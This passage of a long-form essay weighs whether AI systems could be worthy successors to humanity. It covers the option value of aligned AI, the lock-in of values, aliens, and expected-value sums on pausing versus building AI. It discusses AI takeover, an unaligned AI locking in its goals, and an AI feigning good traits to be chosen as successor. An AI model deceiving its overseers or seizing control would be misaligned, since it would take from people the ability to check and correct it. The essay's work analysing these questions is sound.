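Other scientific-sounding measures also have silly maxima. Entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is highest when everything sits at absolute zero and nothing moves. The essay suggests that "intelligence" avoids this objection only because nobody has defined it well enough to find its equally silly maximum, and accuses Faggella of avoiding the objection in the same way by inventing his own word.

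The essay illustrates the pattern with an everyday example, in which a man who loves forests meets a "forest successionist". The successionist asks what is so good about real plants, then offers plastic ones with more of every property the man names. If the man refuses, the successionist calls him a backward hominid and accuses him of depriving future generations of plants that are infinitely more plantlike.

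Several readers objected to this parable. One said plastic trees were obviously worse, and a fair opponent would try to imagine a better forest. This reader's forest had trees the size of coastal redwoods, some bearing peaches and others walnuts, with walkways between them high above the ground. Fireflies and glowing mushrooms would light it at night, wolves and bears would never attack people, and there would be no mosquitoes. The reader also pointed out that loggers have cut down 96% of the old redwood forests on the American West Coast, so the forest the man wants to protect may already be a poor replacement for an older one.

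The reader agreed that anyone whose calculations lead them to prefer a cloud of gas should be extremely sceptical of those calculations, but argued that a successionist doesn't have to maximise anything. In fifty years, someone might know a compassionate, intelligent and poetic AI, say Claude 17, and might prefer to leave it as their descendant instead of having children. They would be judging it in the same ordinary way that people judge their friends. The reader asked why someone who expects to form this preference after getting to know such AIs, without being tricked into it, shouldn't accept it now.

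The superforest is a good answer to the parable, and it also shows how much work a good replacement would take. Somebody who loves forests had to think of each feature and notice what would spoil it. As the reader said, nothing like it occurs naturally. The Claude 17 example is weaker, because the condition about not being tricked is hard to meet. Christiano worried that developers could build an AI to be sympathetic while its goals were those of PepsiCo. A person might be friends with such an AI for fifty years and know its manners well without learning much about what it would do with a galaxy.

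Another reader thought that the essay had criticized the wrong idea. On this reading, potentia is a process in which life becomes more complex while respecting the individuality of humans, rather than a quantity to increase without limit. "Worthy successor" is then a way to ask what kind of process should dominate the future, without assuming that AIs should take over. The reader offered this as a personal interpretation and said that it might not be Faggella's. It is more attractive than valuing capability alone, but most of its appeal comes from respect for individuals, which is a separate value that the word "potentia" doesn't include.

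The essay's own remedy is territoriality. People may defend their slice of the universe and have goals without justifying them objectively, even if someone has "proved" that something else would be better. The superforest reader replied that the staff of AI companies could say the same about their plan to build successors, and that an AI could say it about the whole accessible universe. For an impartialist, the remedy also amounts to giving up impartiality. A third reader felt no more attached to human descendants 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and didn't expect either to share today's values. That reader didn't think we should prefer the descendants just because they are "ours".

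The objection about maximising also applies to measures other than complexity and entropy, such as pleasure. Most people find a galaxy of tiny brains in constant bliss as absurd as the cloud of gas, but a strict hedonist accepts it. The essay's examples show that complexity and entropy are not what anyone values, because nobody defends maximising them. But the examples can't rule out every simple measure this way, so someone who wants to reject the hedonist's galaxy needs a further argument about what makes a life good.

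### Designed successors and default ones

Yudkowsky and Faggella agree on more than their reputations suggest. Neither thinks humanity's successors must be human, and both think some superintelligences would be unworthy successors, since Faggella's list of criteria would be pointless if every superintelligence met it. Someone who wants to build a worthy successor could adopt the standard that Pressman borrows from Yudkowsky in *varieties of doom*, which is that successors should be conscious beings who care about each other and are having fun.

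Yudkowsky and Faggella disagree about what makes a successor good. If a successor had boundless new abilities but felt nothing and cared about nobody, Yudkowsky would call its future worthless, while a measure of potentia alone would rate it very highly. Yudkowsky also wants humane values to keep shaping the future, whereas Faggella thinks human preferences are too narrow a standard for it.

AI companies aren't selecting for the traits that would make a good successor, whatever those are. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that it is easy to train AI systems to maximise profits or get people to click on buttons, and that competition pushes developers towards whatever works best at gaining influence. He first said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem, but then allowed that the problem might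 still be about a third as large without it, because most people want nicer things next year. Neither competition nor the desire for nicer things soon favours systems that care about strangers or have experiences worth having, so one would expect something more like an automated, profit-seeking company.

A good successor could still emerge from such a process, just as evolution produced kindness without aiming at it. But Alexander thinks the kinds of AI he would be comfortable ceding the future to won't appear by default, and Forethought's hand-off essay makes alignment a condition. Every serious proposal for a successor requires traits that someone would have to define, train for and check. Checking is the hardest part, because an AI that wants to be chosen has a strong reason to display the right traits whether or not it has them, and a company that pauses to verify them will fall behind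 one that doesn't.

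## What the comparison implies for delay and other risks

Checking whether an AI would make a good successor takes time, and Christiano thinks aligned AI is the best way to get that time. In his 2018 post, he says people should strongly prefer aligned AI even if they know how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. His reason is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. People with an aligned AI could study the question for a thousand years and then hand over the universe if that still seemed right, but they probably couldn't take it back after handing it to an unaligned AI.

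Suppose that a future under human control is worth 0.05 of the best possible future, while a future under a particular AI has a 10% chance of being worth 0.5 and is otherwise worth nothing. Handing over control immediately has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the same as keeping control forever. If people wait until they know which kind of AI they have, they can hand over control only to the good kind, which raises the expected value to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, nearly twice as much.

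This assumes that they judge perfectly. Let j be the chance that they would hand over to the AI if it is good, and e the chance that they would do so if it is worthless. A correct handover gains 0.45 in a tenth of cases, and a mistaken one loses 0.05 in the other nine-tenths, so the expected value of waiting is

0.05 + 0.045j − 0.045e = 0.05 + 0.045(j − e)

The option adds nothing if people approve good and worthless AIs equally often, or if they would never hand over to anyone. It makes things worse if worthless AIs are better at winning approval than good ones.

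A reader of Barnett's 2024 essay argued that total utilitarians should support alignment work, and potentially a pause, to preserve option value. Barnett replied that this arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. As he sees it, people alive today can either die of old age and be replaced by the next generation of humans, or build advanced AI and risk being replaced by it. AI might also let them live much longer and put their own values into effect, so he doesn't regard delay as neutral.

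Greenblatt answered that the option is worth something to you only if the people who hold it see things roughly as you do and make reasonable choices. He expects many of them to, and Barnett doesn't. So they disagree about option value because they disagree about what humans would do with outer space.

Barnett also asked Shah why the unknown values of AIs should worry him more than those of the next generation of humans. Utilitarianism barely existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, so it might be fragile among humans too. Shah said he would be unhappy if future humans believed they had a duty to enslave their foes, but he expected their values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be. He also thought people might soon set their values much more deliberately than past cultures did. His answer is more convincing for a delay of ten years than for one of several centuries, because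 nobody can say much about who would hold the option centuries from now.

Option value doesn't have to favour humans, though. Another reader of Barnett's essay suggested that people should preserve the range of possible futures, including those where something better replaces humanity. A weak unaligned AI could close off those futures by causing extinction or by preventing more capable AIs from emerging. A successionist can accept this argument, since the first AI able to take over is unlikely to be the best successor anyone could build.

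### Why early choices might last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, argues that human-level AI would make it feasible to preserve a set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. In the paper, a feature of the future is locked in once an event rules out most of the ways that feature could have turned out. Human extinction is one such event. Another is many independent groups leaving for different parts of space, if they can never coordinate again.

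Rulers in the past had to delegate to people with their own aims. An institution staffed by AIs could store its founding values digitally, correct copying errors and keep backups in many places. The AIs' values might still drift as they learned new things. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, or put the question to many copies with different experiences and take a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of having drifted on some question, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 votes, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. Voting doesn't help if the same argument persuades every copy, but a very conservative institution could forbid that line of reasoning, even if this stopped philosophical inquiry.

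If such an institution also dominated the world economically and militarily, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving for other stars. The main limits on its survival would be more powerful aliens and eventually running out of usable resources. *AGI and Lock-in* claims that all this is feasible, not that it is likely, and acknowledges that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could never change. But it also suggests that values might stabilise without much effort once people stop dying, technology stops changing and AIs can reliably pursue any goal.

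An unaligned AI that seized power could use the same techniques to protect its goals, which supports Christiano's claim that a bad handover would be permanent. But the techniques work only with AIs that reliably pursue the values they are given, so solving alignment would also let humans lock in their own values. A government that used aligned AI to make its ideology permanent would destroy option value as thoroughly as a paperclip maximiser. Christiano's argument therefore also requires that the first people with aligned AI avoid irreversible choices, or that others be able to stop them.

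### What would happen to the stars otherwise

A common argument for delaying AI is that a catastrophe that ends civilisation would destroy nearly all future value, while reaching the stars a few years late would lose almost none. On this view, a total utilitarian should accept a delay that reduces the risk even slightly. Barnett objects in *The standard case for delaying AI* that this reasoning fits an asteroid but not an AI takeover, because civilisation would continue under the AIs. He suspects that most people who make the argument have an unstated preference for the human species. He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case, for example by showing that AIs wouldn't be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but says that people rarely provide evidence for one.

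One reader replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be comparable in value to a human one, and that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling his opponents speciesist. Barnett answered that people should suspend judgement until they know more.

Barnett is right that an asteroid and an AI takeover are different kinds of disaster, but the survival of civilisation after a takeover is not enough to defeat the argument for delay. Suppose that the future lasts a billion years and produces value at a steady rate, so that a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of it. Even if an AI future is worth 99% as much as a human one, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a takeover by more than one in a million. A total utilitarian would be indifferent to delay only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in expected value, which Barnett thinks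 is plausible. If an AI future would be only half as good, the argument for delay is still very strong, unless waiting brings its own dangers.

For people alive now, delay is far more harmful. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the population. If advanced AI would have saved them all, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thinks speeding up AI is the more pragmatic personal choice for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. But the size of the risk matters less than how much waiting would reduce it. If five years of work would halve a 15% risk, the delay saves 7.5% of people in expectation, while about 3.6% die in the meantime. If waiting wouldn't change the risk, there is little reason to wait, whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

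The economist Chad Jones has modelled a similar trade-off between extinction and wealth. If each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, a gamble with a one in three chance of extinction can be worth taking in his model. If the benefits of consumption level off faster, the acceptable risk is much lower, except when AI also extends people's lives.

If an asteroid wiped out humanity, aliens might still settle the stars. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman, who works on AI alignment, asked whether a world run by misaligned AI would have substantial value or almost none. One commenter thought such a world would probably be "somewhat worse" than if no spacefaring civilisation ever came from Earth, because of possible aliens, but "considerably better" than if nobody ever made much use of the resources between galaxies. The commenter guessed, with very little confidence,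 that human control would achieve about two-thirds of what the commenter could achieve if put in charge, and AI control about one-ninth. On those figures, AI control is worth about a sixth as much as human control.

A rough calculation shows how much of space aliens would have to settle for this ranking to hold. Let c be the share of our reachable stars that aliens would be expected to settle if nobody from Earth did, and let y be how well they would use those stars compared with humans. If a human future is worth 1, human extinction with no AI successor leaves a future worth cy. If y is 0.5, an AI future worth a sixth of a human one is worse than extinction when c is above one-third. In the first case of the simple model, an AI future is worth about 0.04 of a human one, so c only needs to be above about 8%.

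Soares gives some reasons not to count on aliens. He expects the nearest ones to be more than 100 million light-years away, so many stars could stay empty for a very long time. His wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, in which case their AI might arrive instead. He also puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species being sentient. He still thinks an average alien civilisation would be much better than an empty universe, but he doesn't want humanity to destroy itself in the hope that aliens will do better.

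A commenter on *Worse than an unaligned AGI* preferred the chance that decent aliens would one day colonise the galaxy to a paperclip AI with humanity's memories taking over the universe. If the paperclip AI's future is worthless, any chance of decent aliens is better. A reader of Christiano's post similarly thought that if valuable alien life could exist within reach, a worthless AI that kept expanding would be much worse than nuclear extinction. It would be worse because it expands; a paperclip maximiser that never left the solar system would take almost nothing from anyone else.

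The commenter who valued AI control at one-ninth said that about half the value of misaligned AI might come from acausal trade, in which civilisations that can't communicate benefit each other by predicting what the other would do. Another commenter in Neyman's discussion guessed that misaligned AI had negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to moral views that focus on suffering. They also worried that such an AI would compete to manipulate vulnerable minds elsewhere. If this second commenter is right, even a permanently empty universe would be better than an AI takeover.

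### Pressman's two buttons

Delaying AI can also be dangerous, and Pressman's essay compares the dangers of waiting with those of building it. He imagines two buttons. The pause button pauses AI development for thirty years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people. The survivors never rebuild an industrial civilisation because they no longer have easy access to fossil fuels. The build button has a 10% chance of killing everyone and replacing them with AIs that settle the universe and create 70% as much value as humans would have. Pressman says he would press the build button, but would choose the pause button if the successor were a paperclip maximiser.

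He estimates that a small population surviving on Earth for a million years after the collapse would live about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life in total. He compares this with Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years for a civilisation that uses the accessible universe well. The collapse can therefore count as zero. If every other outcome counts as 1, the expected values are

Pause: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

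Build: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

The build button has the higher expected value even if the successor is worthless, at 0.90 compared with 0.85 for the pause. So on his own numbers, Pressman shouldn't switch buttons to avoid a paperclip maximiser. The pause is better only if the successor is worth less than −0.5, meaning that its future is more than half as bad as a human future is good. His estimate that successors have a one in three chance of being worth having therefore makes no difference to this choice. Fewer living people also die in expectation if he builds, 10% compared with about 14%.

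To generalise, let p be the chance of collapse after a pause, q the chance of replacement if people build AI, and v the value of the successor's future. Pausing is worth 1 − p and building is worth 1 − q(1 − v), so building is better when

q(1 − v) < p

With p fixed at 0.15, the successor has to meet the following standard:

| Chance of replacement (q) | Building is better if v is above |
|---|---|
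| 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |

The value of the successor's future affects the choice only if replacement is more likely than collapse, or if that future would be worse than nothing. When q is 0.30, Pressman's successor, worth 0.7 of a human future, passes, but an AI worth a sixth of one fails.

The rule also depends on the collapse being final, but survivors might rebuild without fossil fuels, or aliens might eventually use the stars. If the future after a collapse is worth k, building is better when q(1 − v) < p(1 − k). With his original probabilities and a worthless successor, Pressman would be right to switch to the pause button if k were above one-third.

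His buttons are unrealistic in another way. The pause removes all the danger from AI, although people would presumably build it afterwards, and the build button removes the danger of nuclear war. A fairer comparison would count only the extra risk of collapse that a pause causes, along with the danger from AI that remains when it ends. Suppose that a pause adds 5 percentage points to the risk of collapse and reduces the chance of replacement from 30% to 10%. Then

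No pause: 1 − 0.3(1 − v)

Pause: 0.95 × [1 − 0.1(1 − v)]

If the successor is worth 0.04, pausing gives 0.86 and not pausing gives 0.71. If it is worth 0.84, as in the earlier case with valuable by-products, pausing gives 0.93 and not pausing gives 0.95. The two options are equal when the successor's value, v, is about 0.76. These probabilities are invented too, but here the choice does depend on how good the successor would be.

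### Alignment, pauses and extinction

Alignment research is the easiest policy to support. Even Barnett wants it for the sake of existing people, and it is also good for the far future if human control is better than AI control in expectation. An impartialist might still oppose particular projects, such as research that speeds up AI development more than it improves safety, or that would mainly help a small group take power.

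Some of this research could also improve the AIs that escape control. Greenblatt thinks influencing the preferences of AIs that will seize power would be extremely valuable even if Barnett's arguments are correct. If the chance of a takeover is 30% and the successor is worth 0.04, raising its value to 0.14 adds 0.03 to the expected value of the future, about as much as lowering the chance of a takeover by three percentage points.

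The case for a pause depends on more than how aligned and unaligned AI compare. A pause has to reduce the danger from AI by more than it adds to other dangers, and the people who control AI afterwards have to use the time well. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would. Soares supports a delay but thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using it well. A permanent ban would also lose option value, because people could never build a better successor, however much they learned.

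Extinction risks that leave no AI successor, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, may matter more or less than AI takeover. The table extends the earlier comparison between a takeover and an asteroid to include possible aliens, with the value of a human future set at 1.

| Assumptions | Lost in an AI takeover | Lost if humans die out and leave no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI future worth 0.04, no aliens | 0.96 | 1.00 |
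| AI future worth 0.84, no aliens | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| AI future worth 0.04, later alien settlement worth 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

If unaligned AIs would do nearly as well as humans, reducing asteroid risk by a percentage point is worth about six times as much as reducing takeover risk by the same amount. If they would waste stars that aliens would otherwise have used, the takeover is the worse disaster. One reader of Barnett's essay cited the possibility that misaligned AI isn't clearly bad as one reason for moving from AI safety towards animal welfare. But the same argument could equally lead someone to work on preventing pandemics. A pandemic that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves would leave nobody to build a successor, so successionists have as much reason to prevent it as anyone who wants humans to stay in charge.
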